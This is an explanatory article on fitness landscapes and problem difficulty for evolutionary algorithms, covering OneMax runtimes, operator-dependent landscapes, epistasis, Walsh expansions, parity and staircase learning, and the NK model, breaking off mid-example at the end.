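# What makes a problem hard for evolutionary search, and whether the same notions apply to reward-driven agents

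## What is a fitness landscape, and how does evolutionary search move across it?

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on biological evolution. The user supplies a fitness function, which scores each candidate solution, and the program looks for the highest-scoring candidate by varying the ones it has and keeping the better results. It needs no formula for the answer and no derivative of the score, so it is useful for awkward problems such as timetabling. It solves some problems within a few hundred trials but fails almost completely on others of the same size. Most of the standard explanations for this difference use the idea of a fitness landscape.

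### A genetic algorithm, step by step

The best-known method in the family is the genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland set out in 1975. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, lays out the standard version. Candidates are strings of 0s and 1s of a fixed length, and each string encodes one possible solution. The algorithm starts from a population of random strings and then repeats a cycle, called a generation:

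1. Score every string with the fitness function.
2. Select. Each string receives copies in proportion to its fitness divided by the population's average fitness. In one common scheme a string with a ratio of 1.36 gets one copy for certain and a 0.36 chance of a second.
3. Cross over. Pair the copies at random and, with some set probability, cut both strings of a pair at the same random point and exchange the tails.
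4. Mutate. Flip each bit with a small probability, typically under 1%.

Suppose the fitness of a six-bit string is the number of 1s in it, and the population is 110100, 011011, 000100 and 000000. The scores are 3, 4, 1 and 0, and the average is 2. So 011011 gets two copies, 110100 gets one copy and an even chance of another, 000100 has an even chance of one copy, and 000000 disappears. Crossing 110100 with 011011 after the second bit gives 111011, which scores 5, more than either parent, and 010100, which scores 2. Mutating the fourth bit of 111011 would then give 111111, the highest-scoring string.

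Researchers usually measure search effort by the number of evaluations, meaning the number of candidates the algorithm scores before it finds the best one. This number matters because evaluations can be slow. In Whitley's example, each one takes an hour, so running 50 generations of 200 strings, or 10,000 evaluations, takes more than a year. Scoring every possible string is impractical when strings are long, since there are 2^n binary strings of length n.

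For proofs, theorists usually simplify the method to a single string with no crossover. Doerr (2018) defines the two standard versions in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination*. Randomized local search flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the new string if it is at least as fit as the old one. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm uses the same rule for keeping strings but flips each bit independently, normally with probability 1/n for a string of length n, so it can change several bits at once or none.

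### Wright's picture and the formal definition

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the landscape image in 1932 to explain how a species could find good combinations of genes when the possible combinations far outnumber the particles in the universe. *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) reconstructs his argument. Wright imagined each combination surrounded by those that differ from it in a single gene, added fitness as height, and drew the result as a contour map with peaks and valleys. He wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but higher peaks may lie beyond the valleys. He saw the problem of evolution as how a species gets from a lower peak to a higher one.

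The flat map is a poor guide to the real space. Wright himself estimated that a faithful version would need about 9,000 dimensions, and Malan and Engelbrecht (2013), in *A survey of techniques for characterising fitness landscapes*, quote Wright's later admission that the drawing "is useless for mathematical purposes". Pigliucci objects that no measure of distance lets anyone pack genotypes side by side on a sheet in this way, so even the contour lines have no clear meaning. Intuitions from hill walking can mislead because a 100-bit string has 100 one-bit neighbours, far more than the handful of directions leading away from a point on a map, and a valley that looks impassable on paper may have a way round it in another dimension.

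The formal definition drops the drawing and keeps the idea. As Malan and Engelbrecht report it from the theoretical chemist Peter Stadler, a landscape has three parts:

- a set X of candidates,
- a notion of neighbourhood on X, which says which candidates are one step apart,
- a fitness function f that gives each candidate a number.

A local optimum is a candidate with no fitter neighbour, though something fitter may exist elsewhere. A plateau is a connected region of equal fitness, where selection gives no direction. Gasse, Heinen and colleagues (2026) add in *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring* that a flat region traps a search only if every step out of it lowers fitness. If even one exit raises fitness, a search that accepts equal scores can wander across the region and eventually leave.

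### OneMax, the easy case

OneMax, the standard example of an easy problem, defines the fitness of an n-bit string as its number of 1s. The six-bit example above was an instance of it. If two strings are neighbours when they differ in one bit, every string except all 1s has a fitter neighbour, because flipping any 0 raises the fitness. The landscape therefore has a single peak, and every uphill step leads toward it.

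The expected cost of randomized local search follows from a short calculation. If the string has i ones, a random flip hits one of the missing positions with probability (n − i)/n, so the next improvement takes n/(n − i) tries on average. Flips that destroy a 1 cost a try and change nothing, since the algorithm keeps the old string. Adding up the waits from i = 0 to i = n − 1 gives

n · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

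which is roughly n ln n + 0.577n. Collecting a full set of n coupons takes exactly as long when each purchase contains a random one, and *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) derives the sum for that problem in the same level-by-level way. A random starting string already has about half its 1s. Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, show that this head start lowers the expected number of steps to n ln(n/2) + 0.577n + 1/2, up to a vanishing error. For n = 100 that comes to about 449 steps. The last five missing 1s take about 228 of them, because by then nearly every flip hits a bit that is already right.

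The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm is slower by a factor of about e, or 2.72. To gain the last 1, it has to flip that bit and leave the other n − 1 alone, which happens with probability close to 1/(en). *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) gives the expected time as en ln n − 1.89n plus smaller terms, or a little over 1,060 steps for n = 100. Both algorithms thus need on the order of n log n evaluations, so doubling the string length somewhat more than doubles the number of evaluations. Blind guessing hits the right 100-bit string with probability 2^−100 per try, so it needs about 10^30 tries.

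Doerr gives a short proof of a theorem by Carsten Witt which, put simply, shows that OneMax is the fastest problem with a single best string for a broad class of searches that rely on mutation alone. These searches therefore need at least order n log n evaluations on any such problem, and the interesting question about a hard one is how many more they need, and why.

### Changing the operator changes the landscape

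The OneMax calculation also depended on using one-bit flips, so the fitness function alone does not make the problem easy. An operator is the step that turns one or more candidates into a new one, and it determines which candidates are neighbours. Jones argued in *One Operator, One Landscape*, a 1995 Santa Fe Institute working paper, that each operator has its own landscape, even when the fitness function stays the same.

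Three-bit strings are enough to show this, using two operators and two fitness functions. One operator is the one-bit flip. The other is the tail flip, which picks a position and flips every bit from there to the end. One-point crossover between a string and its exact opposite does the same thing. Each operator gives every string three neighbours. The first fitness function is OneMax. The second, called Zigzag here, awards 1 point if the string starts with a 1, 2 points if the first two bits differ, and 1 point if the last two bits differ.

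| String | One-bit-flip neighbours | Tail-flip neighbours | OneMax | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 100, 010, 001 | 111, 011, 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 101, 011, 000 | 110, 010, 000 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 110, 000, 011 | 101, 001, 011 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 111, 001, 010 | 100, 000, 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 000, 110, 101 | 011, 111, 101 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 001, 111, 100 | 010, 110, 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 110 | 010, 100, 111 | 001, 101, 111 | 2 | 2 |
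| 111 | 011, 101, 110 | 000, 100, 110 | 3 | 1 |

With one-bit flips, OneMax has a single peak at 111. With tail flips, 011 becomes a trap. It scores 2 and its neighbours score 1, 0 and 1, so a search that never accepts a lower score cannot leave it. Zigzag's best string is 101. Tail flips can reach it from any string by uphill steps, but with one-bit flips 010 is a trap, since it scores 3 and its neighbours score 2, 0 and 2. How hard a problem is therefore depends on the search method as well.

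The encoding matters for the same reason. If we rewrite each string as a record of three facts (does it start with 1, do the first two bits differ, do the last two differ), every tail flip changes exactly one entry. In that encoding, Zigzag is OneMax with unequal weights. Weise, Chiong and Tang (2012) make the general point in *Evolutionary Optimization* that the shape of the landscape depends on the representation as well as the objective.

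The same effect occurs outside toy strings. Gasse and colleagues study the dominating set problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network such that every point is either in the set or next to a member of it. In a star, where one hub is joined to five outer points, the best answer is the hub alone. The set of all five outer points is also valid, and it is a local optimum that traps a search limited to adding or removing one point at a time. Removing an outer point leaves that point uncovered, and adding the hub makes the set bigger. If swaps are also allowed, the search can exchange one outer point for the hub, which keeps the size at five, and then remove the other four outer points one at a time. Gasse and colleagues prove that under add-or-remove moves, every tree (a network without loops) has such traps, except for a special family and finitely many small cases. They also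 prove that no tree has traps when swaps are allowed. Certain networks built from six-point rings keep their traps even with swaps, and the route to the best answer may be very long even where there are no traps.

*PRISM* (2026) measures the mismatch between operator and problem when candidates are orderings of 16 items. Some of its test problems reward placing items in particular slots, which suits an operator that swaps two items. Others reward putting one item before another, which suits moving a single item, and others reward particular pairs of neighbours, which suits reversing a stretch of the list. The matched operator solved the three kinds in 405, 396 and 1,199 generations, while mismatched operators often reached the cap of 10,000 generations without finding the best ordering. These are deliberately pure cases, and real problems mix the types. Using four operators equally eliminated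 the failures but took 1.1 to 4.1 times as long as the matched operator. It is probably the sensible default when the problem type is unknown.

Crossover takes two parents, so it defines neighbours for pairs of strings rather than single strings. Jones treats crossover and selection as having their own landscapes alongside the mutation landscape, so a full genetic algorithm moves on several landscapes at once. Malan and Engelbrecht observe that writers often leave the neighbourhood unstated, usually meaning one-bit flips on bit strings.

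### Schemata

The search can also be described in terms of patterns instead of neighbours. A schema is a pattern that fixes some positions of a string and marks each free position with a star, so `1*0` matches 100 and 110. Its order is the number of fixed positions, which is two for `1*0`. The schema average is the mean fitness of all the strings that match it. For OneMax on three bits, `1**` matches 100, 101, 110 and 111, which score 1, 2, 2 and 3, so its average is 2, while the average for `0**` is 1. For Zigzag the same two averages are 2.5 and 1.5. In both cases the half of the space with the higher average contains the best string, but this does not hold for every fitness function.

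A genetic algorithm scores only whole strings and never computes these averages, though one could estimate them from its population. The population is a random sample only in the first generation, because selection then favors strings that have scored well. In Whitley's example, nine of 21 strings match 1**, and their mean fitness is 1.089 times the population average. Selection in proportion to fitness should give that schema 9.8 copies, and in Whitley's run it got 11. Every string of length L matches 2^L − 1 schemata, not counting the all-star pattern, so a single round of selection changes the shares of many schemata at once. Holland based his explanation of why genetic algorithms work on this fact.

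### Six ways for a problem to be hard

The classic explanations of difficulty use the vocabulary above, and they overlap.

- On a rugged landscape fitness changes abruptly between neighbours, usually with many local optima as a result.
- In a needle-in-a-haystack problem one candidate scores high and all the others score the same, so no score short of the best gives any hint.
- Some problems have only one or a few paths to the solution, along which fitness does rise, but a search may miss the path or need an enormous number of steps to follow it.
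- In a deceptive problem, following the available fitness signal leads away from the best solution (no one is lying; the slope points the wrong way).
- Epistasis is interaction between parts, so that the effect of changing one part depends on the others, as in Zigzag, where flipping the middle bit of 000 gains 3 points and flipping the middle bit of 101 loses 3.
- Building blocks, which are short schemata with few fixed positions and above-average fitness, may fail to combine into better strings when crossover brings them together.

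Malan and Engelbrecht conclude from the literature up to 2013 that no single factor of this kind is necessary or sufficient for a problem to be hard.

### From finished solutions to accumulated reward

An agent is a system that acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and may get a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and the return is the total or average reward the agent collects under that policy.

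In principle, the definition of a landscape also applies to reward-driven agents, with policies as the candidates, return as the fitness, and an operator that alters policies. The result is a return landscape. *A Survey of Advances in Landscape Analysis for Optimisation* (2021) lists an analysis of policy search spaces in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, among recent applications. But in the classic theory, the fitness function scores finished solutions, and the search ends when it reaches the best one. Many agents never produce a finished solution. For example, a warehouse robot that earns a point for every parcel it moves keeps earning for as long as it runs, and no state of the warehouse counts as the solution. It is unclear what a needle, a narrow path or a misleading slope would be for such an agent, or whether the old explanations of difficulty still apply,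 a question that the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo raised in 2013.

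## What is epistasis, and does more of it always mean a harder problem?

Several other explanations of difficulty depend on epistasis, which is interaction between the positions of a string in their effect on fitness. Without it, each position would add its own fixed amount to fitness, so a search could settle the positions one at a time and there would be no second peak. More interaction can make a problem harder, but some functions with very strong interactions are exactly as easy as OneMax.

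### Four cases with two positions

William Bateson and colleagues introduced the word in 1907, when crosses between organisms did not produce offspring in the expected proportions. Geneticists now use it more broadly: two mutations show epistasis if the effect of one on fitness depends on whether the other is present. Evolutionary computation uses the same definition, with bits in place of genes. For two bits, the amount of interaction is

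e = f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00),

which is zero when each bit's contribution is independent of the other.

Interactions differ in whether one bit can reverse the effect of changing the other. Ribeca, Castro and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds in *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes*, and the table adds the case without interaction. Each pair of effects in the table gives the change in fitness when the other bit is 0, then when it is 1.

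| Case | f(00) | f(10) | f(01) | f(11) | Setting the first bit to 1 | Setting the second bit to 1 | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | +4, +4 | +1, +1 | 0 |
| Magnitude epistasis | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | +4, +8 | +1, +5 | 4 |
| Simple sign epistasis | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | −1, +3 | +1, +5 | 4 |
| Reciprocal sign epistasis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1, +3 | −1, +3 | 4 |

With magnitude epistasis, each bit changes how much the other helps, but never whether it helps. With simple sign epistasis, one bit is harmful unless the other is present. With reciprocal sign epistasis, each bit is harmful alone but helpful when the other is present. For example, a bacterium that makes a toxin without a pump to export it may poison itself, and one that makes the pump without the toxin wastes energy, but one that makes both can kill its competitors.

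The amount of interaction is 4 in all three interacting cases, but they are not equally hard for a search that flips one bit at a time and never accepts a loss. Under magnitude epistasis, the search can reach 11 from 00 by flipping the bits in either order. Under simple sign epistasis, only one order works. Under reciprocal sign epistasis, the search cannot leave 00.

### Two peaks require reciprocal sign epistasis

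If a two-bit landscape has two peaks, they must be at opposite corners, because two neighbours cannot both be peaks. Flipping either bit at either peak therefore lowers fitness, which is the definition of reciprocal sign epistasis.

For longer strings, suppose all fitness values differ and the landscape has two peaks. Among all routes of single flips between the peaks, choose one whose lowest point is as high as possible, and call that point x. The route's neighbours of x are both fitter than x, and they differ from it in two different bits, i and j. Now consider the string w that differs from x in both bits. If w were fitter than x, the route could go through w instead and its lowest point would be higher, which contradicts the choice of route. So w is less fit than x. Flipping i therefore raises fitness at x but lowers it once j has flipped, and the same holds with i and j swapped. Ribeca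 and colleagues state the general theorem that a landscape with K peaks contains at least K − 1 squares of four strings like this one.

The converse fails, because a third bit can provide a way round. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, draws such a detour, and these numbers reproduce it:

| | First two bits 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
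| Third bit 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Third bit 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

While the third bit is 0, the first two show reciprocal sign epistasis and 000 looks like a local peak. But a search can set the third bit, set the other two, and then clear the third, with fitness rising at each step from 2 to 3, 4, 5 and 6. The landscape has only one peak. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme result in their review, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*. With enough positions, a landscape can have a single peak even though almost any pair of positions, in any background, shows reciprocal sign epistasis. They also note that no known condition on small groups of positions guarantees a given number of peaks.

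Simple sign epistasis creates no extra peaks but lengthens some routes. In the table of four cases, a search at 10 can go straight to 11, or it can clear the first bit, set the second and then set the first again, with fitness rising at every step. Ribeca and colleagues prove that uphill paths that undo an earlier change exist exactly when the landscape has simple sign epistasis. Kaznatcheev shows that on some single-peaked landscapes without reciprocal sign epistasis, a search that picks random uphill steps needs a number of steps that grows faster than any power of n, even though every string has an uphill route to the peak of fewer than n steps.

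In measured biological landscapes, simple sign epistasis is more common than reciprocal sign epistasis when interactions are weak. Ribeca and colleagues derive both frequencies for a broad class of random landscapes from the correlation between a mutation's effects in two backgrounds that differ by one other mutation. At a correlation of 0.9, their formulas predict simple sign epistasis in about 22% of mutation pairs and reciprocal sign epistasis in about 3%. The formulas fit small landscapes from laboratory experiments well. RNA is an exception because its folding depends on matched pairs of letters, and changing one letter breaks the match. In a computed landscape for a stretch of viral RNA, 20% of pairs showed simple sign epistasis and 18% showed reciprocal sign epistasis.

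### The Walsh expansion

The table of four cases handles two bits at a time. The Walsh expansion covers groups of any size. Let s_i be +1 if bit i is 0 and −1 if it is 1. Every function on n-bit strings is then a sum with one term for each subset S of positions:

f(x) = Σ_S w_S · (product of s_i over the positions i in S).

The coefficient w_S is the average, over all strings, of f(x) times that product. The order of a term is the number of positions in S. The order-zero term is the average fitness, the order-one terms are the contributions of individual bits, and all terms of order two or more are epistasis.

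Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, work through the function that reads two bits as a binary number and squares it. Its values at 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 4 and 9, as shown in the magnitude row of the table.

1. The average is 14/4 = 3.5.
2. Strings with a 1 in the first position average 6.5, which is 3 above the overall average, so w_1 = −3. The sign is negative because s_1 is −1 for these strings.
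3. Strings with a 1 in the second position average 5, so w_2 = −1.5.
4. These terms predict 3.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 8 for the string 11. The true value is 9, so w_12 = 1.

The result is f = 3.5 − 3s_1 − 1.5s_2 + s_1s_2. The pair coefficient always equals e/4, so it is 1 in all three interacting rows. The rows differ in their order-one terms. Setting the first bit to 1 changes fitness by −2(w_1 + w_12·s_2). The sign of this change depends on the second bit only if w_12 is larger in size than w_1, and the same rule applies to the second bit with w_2. In the magnitude row the single-bit coefficients are 3 and 1.5 in size, both above 1, so neither bit's effect reverses. In the simple sign row they are 0.5 and 1.5, so only the first bit's effect reverses. In the reciprocal row both are 0.5, so both effects reverse.

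Epistasis also depends on the encoding. Zigzag, the three-bit function from the previous section, becomes 2 − 0.5s_1 − s_1s_2 − 0.5s_2s_3. Its highest order is two, and the second and third bits contribute nothing on their own. In the encoding that made Zigzag a weighted OneMax, each of these products is a single bit, so the epistasis disappears.

Geneticists also use the Walsh-Hadamard transform. Faure, Lehner and colleagues (2024), in *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis*, describe it as a rigorous framework for calculating genetic interactions. *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories* analyzes six measured sets of five mutations by order of interaction and finds interactions among more than two mutations in all of them. A full calculation needs the fitness of all 2^n strings, and Forrest and Mitchell point out that running the genetic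 algorithm takes far less computation.

For a genetic algorithm, a term's order affects how soon the population contains information about it. The average fitness of a schema depends only on terms whose positions the schema fixes. For example, `*11` matches 011 and 111, and the three-way term raises the fitness of one by as much as it lowers the other's, so it cancels in their average. A random population contains many examples of schemata that fix few positions and few examples of those that fix many, so low-order terms can be estimated well first. In 1980 Albert Bethke therefore suggested that a function should be easy if its coefficients shrink quickly as order rises.

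### Parity, the purest interaction

Parity gives a string 1 point if it contains an even number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Its expansion is 0.5 + 0.5·s_1s_2…s_n, so its only term besides the average is of the highest possible order. Any schema that leaves even one position free averages exactly 0.5, so knowing all the bits but one doesn't help predict the score.

Maximising parity is still trivial, because half of all strings are optimal and flipping any bit of a non-optimal string makes it optimal. In the hard version, the search must discover which positions a hidden parity uses. A candidate is a subset of positions, and its fitness is the share of random inputs on which its parity agrees with the hidden one. The right subset scores 100%. Every other subset scores exactly 50%, even if it is wrong about only one position. With 20 positions there are more than a million subsets, and the scores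 don't indicate which to try next.

Unlike a parity, a hidden "and" gives partial credit for partial answers. If the rule is "bits 1 and 2 are both 1", the guess "always true" agrees with it on 25% of inputs and the guess "bit 1 is 1" agrees on 75%. Leslie Valiant formalised this contrast in a theory of which functions evolution can learn. As *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) recounts, he proved that "and" rules of this kind are evolvable on uniformly random inputs and parities are not. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives the general criterion that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when a learner can learn it using only the correlations between the target and functions the learner chooses.

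High order alone does not make a sum of parities hard to maximise either. Reiko Tanese built test functions by adding 32 parities, each over eight randomly chosen positions, with signs set so that one string maximised every term. Forrest and Mitchell ran a genetic algorithm on 20 such functions with 32-bit strings and never found the optimum. With 128-bit strings, the algorithm found it in 19 of 20 runs. Simple hill climbing found it in none of the runs on 32 bits and in all 20 on 128 bits. The order and number of terms were the same in both settings, but the parities overlapped less on the longer strings. On 32 bits, each position belongs to eight parities on average, so a flip that repairs one is likely to break others. On 128 bits, each position belongs to only two on average.

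### Strong interactions that stay easy

Strong epistasis does not always make a problem harder. Suppose the fitness of a string is 99 raised to the number of 1s it contains. On three bits the possible values are 1, 99, 9,801 and 970,299. The average over all eight strings is 125,000 and the three-way coefficient is −117,649, so the highest-order interaction is almost as large in magnitude as the average. Randomized local search still behaves as it does on OneMax, where fitness is the number of 1s, because it only compares two strings at a time and both functions rank strings the same way. The interactions change how much each added 1 increases fitness, but it always increases it.

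The same reasoning covers all monotone functions, where changing 0s to 1s always raises fitness. They may contain interactions of every order, but they have no sign epistasis, and flipping one bit at a time solves them as fast as OneMax. Flipping several bits at once can be much slower. *Optimizing Monotone Functions Can Be Difficult* (2010) proves that the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs order n log n steps if it flips fewer than one bit on average, but can need exponential time at a sufficiently high mutation rate. *A General Dichotomy of Evolutionary Algorithms on Monotone Functions* (2018) shows that exponential time is possible from about 2.13 flips per step upward. The proof uses functions in which a changing subset of bits matters much more than the rest, so an algorithm that flips many bits improves that subset while making the others worse.

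Some problems stay easy even with sign epistasis if the positions can be settled in order. For example, a three-bit string could earn separate points for having an even number of 1s in the first bit alone, in the first two bits, and in all three. The table compares three ways of setting the points.

| String | Points 0, 0, 1 (parity) | Points 1, 1, 1 | Points 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
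| 001 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With equal points, search can get stuck at 110, which scores 2 while its neighbours score 1, 0 and 1. With points 4, 2 and 1, the only peak is 000. The two functions have terms on the same subsets of positions and differ only in their weights. In the weighted version, the first bit's own term outweighs the later terms combined, so 0 is always the better choice for that bit. Once the first bit is 0, 0 is also the better choice for the second, and then for the third.

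Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, call landscapes with such an ordering conditionally smooth. For a chain of n positions, the paper's bound on the expected number of random uphill steps is n + (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, or 4,951 for n = 100. But on some other conditionally smooth landscapes, a search that always takes the steepest uphill step needs exponentially many steps.

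The amount of epistasis does not determine how hard a problem is, because difficulty also depends on whether interactions reverse the effect of single steps and whether the search can fix the positions in some order. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2019) makes a related criticism of work with the NK model, which generates random landscapes with an adjustable number of interaction partners per position. Researchers often treat that number as a scale of difficulty, but summary measures such as epistasis variance do not show whether an interaction helps or hurts. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) finds that landscapes with similar amounts of reciprocal sign epistasis can differ substantially in their number of peaks. Some epistasis is still necessary for many kinds of difficulty. *Surprise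 Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) cites an argument that deceptive functions cannot have low epistasis, though functions with high epistasis need not be deceptive.

### Parities and staircases in neural networks

Neural network theorists have drawn much the same distinction. In their standard setting, a network sees random strings of +1s and −1s, each labelled with the value of an unknown target function. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce its prediction error. The task resembles finding a hidden parity, with networks as the candidates and a score that measures how well they predict.

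In 2021 Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues described targets with a "staircase" property, such as s_1 + s_1s_2 + s_1s_2s_3. The network can learn s_1 first because it correlates with the label on its own, and each later term then adds only one new position. A target with only s_1s_2s_3 has no such first step. A later version, the merged staircase, allows a term to build on several earlier ones, as in s_1 + s_2 + s_1s_2s_3. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) defines the merged staircase property as the ability to order the target's Walsh terms so that each includes at most one position that no earlier term used.

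Leap complexity relaxes that limit. It is the largest number of new positions that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. Staircases have leap 1, s_1 + s_1s_2s_3 has leap 2, and a single parity on k positions has leap k. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends the family to hierarchical staircases, in which a new term can combine a limited number of earlier ones.

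According to earlier results summarised in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026), two-layer networks learn staircase functions quickly but need superpolynomially more updates for functions whose high-order terms cannot build on lower ones. *The Generative Leap* (2025) shows that when inputs have d normally distributed coordinates, learning a parity on r of them takes on the order of d^(r/2) training examples, which is optimal for a broad class of efficient algorithms. Ignoring constant factors, with d = 100 that is 100 examples for r = 2 and a million for r = 6. Such a parity has a leap of r, while staircase parities have a leap of at most 1.

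Leaps also predict the order in which a network learns different directions. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a target that is the sum of two units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The network first learns the direction midway between the two units, which has leap 1 and therefore a signal that is visible from a random start. It later learns the direction that separates them, which has leap 2 and a weaker signal.

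Gradient methods have one advantage over a search that compares only final scores. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) recounts a finding by Boaz Barak and colleagues that, on a parity with few relevant positions, gradient descent can gradually strengthen the relevant inputs while accuracy stays flat for a long time. An evolutionary algorithm that compared only accuracies would have no progress to select for. But gradient descent cannot learn the class of all parities in polynomially many steps. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that a downhill path leads out of a half-learned parity on n bits, but any such path has order at least n/2, so it is extremely flat at the start when n is large.

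## When does a rugged landscape trap a search?

When changes interact so that each can reverse the other's effect, a landscape can have several peaks, and a search that accepts only improvements stops at the first peak it reaches. In the standard model of rugged landscapes, more peaks tend to mean a harder problem. But a search can sometimes easily reach the highest points of a landscape with hundreds of peaks, and climbing a landscape with a single peak can take an astronomical number of steps.

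### The NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model in the late 1980s to generate landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. Each position in a string of N bits contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its own bit and the bits at K other positions. A table of random numbers, drawn once and then fixed, gives the contribution for every combination of those K + 1 bits. The string's fitness is the average of the N contributions.

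An instance with N = 3 and K = 1 needs four numbers per position. Here each position's partner is the next position, and the third position's partner is the first.

| Own bit, partner's bit | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In the string 110, position 1 has a 1 and a partner of 1, so it contributes 0.8. Position 2 has a 1 and a partner of 0 and contributes 0.5. Position 3 has a 0 and a partner of 1 and contributes 0.2. The average is 0.5. The same calculation for all eight strings gives:

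| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

This landscape has two peaks, 000 and 111. The neighbours of 000 score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, so a search that flips one bit at a time and never accepts a lower score cannot leave 000, even though 111 scores higher.

At K = 0 every position has a better bit regardless of the others, so there is one peak and the problem is OneMax with unequal weights. At K = N − 1 every flip changes every contribution, so a string's fitness is independent of its neighbours' fitness. A string is a peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours. The string and its neighbours are equally likely to be the fittest of the N + 1, so the string is a peak with probability 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). That is about 93 for N = 10 and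 13,797 for N = 18. Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014), in *Local Optima Networks*, counted the peaks in 30 random landscapes with N = 18 and K = 17 and found 13,801 on average.

The formula also bears on an old dispute in biology. As *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) recounts, Wright expected many peaks, while the statistician Ronald Fisher thought that most genotypes would be saddles, with at least one way up. In the random limit, Fisher is right that most genotypes are not peaks, since the share that are peaks shrinks as N grows. Wright is also right that there are many peaks, because their number grows almost as fast as the number of genotypes.

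### Autocorrelation along a random walk

Counting peaks exactly requires scoring every string. The usual shortcut, which the physicist Edward Weinberger proposed in 1990, is to take a random walk across the landscape, record the fitness at each step, and calculate the autocorrelation r(s), which is the correlation between fitness values s steps apart. When r(1) is near 1, neighbours have similar fitness, and when it is near 0, knowing one string's fitness doesn't help predict its neighbour's.

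In the three-bit instance, the average fitness is 0.475. The correlation r(1) is the average product of neighbours' deviations from that value, taken over the 12 pairs of neighbours and divided by the variance, which gives −0.16. For OneMax on three bits, r(1) is 0.33. In the NK model, a single flip replaces on average K + 1 of the N contributions with unrelated random numbers and leaves the rest unchanged, so r(1) is roughly 1 − (K + 1)/N.

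Autocorrelation also follows from the Walsh expansion of the previous section, as Stadler shows for a wide class of landscapes in *Fitness Landscapes*. On n-bit strings, a term of order p has r(1) = 1 − 2p/n, and r(1) for the whole function is the average over its terms, weighted by their share of the variance. For n = 100, r(1) is 0.98 for OneMax and 0.96 for a function with only pairwise terms.

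The correlation length is the sum of r(0), r(1), r(2) and so on. It is roughly the number of steps before fitness along the walk is no longer correlated with fitness at the start. Stadler describes a conjecture that estimates the number of peaks by dividing the total number of strings by the number within one correlation length of any given string. Two of the landscapes that Stadler reports, both with 20 bits, can be used to check this estimate.

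- In a purely random landscape the correlation length is about 1, and 21 strings lie within one step (the string itself and its neighbours). The estimate is 2^20/21 = 49,932, and the actual count was 49,935.
- In a model of a disordered magnet with only pairwise interactions, the correlation length is 5. There are 21,700 strings within five steps, so the estimate is 48. The actual count was 70.

(Stadler counts minima, which become peaks if the sign of the fitness changes.) The conjecture is therefore a good guide to the order of magnitude, at least for "typical" landscapes without special structure.

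Autocorrelation can mislead badly on other landscapes. The previous section described a function equal to 99 raised to the number of 1s. On three bits its r(1) is −0.13, close to the −0.16 of the two-peak instance above, although it is as easy to climb as OneMax. Autocorrelation depends on the size of fitness differences, not just on which string is fitter. Parity has an r(1) of −1, the lowest possible, because every flip changes the score, yet maximising it takes at most one flip.

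The result also depends on the operator. Stadler reports that functions with low-order interactions look smoother under mutation, while crossover appears to suit functions with high-order interactions.

### Clustered peaks and scattered peaks

The arrangement of the peaks can matter more than their number. Suppose seven candidates stand in a row, each a neighbour of the ones beside it, and compare two orderings of the same seven fitness values:

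- clustered: 3, 0, 5, 1, 7, 2, 9
- scattered: 7, 0, 5, 1, 3, 2, 9

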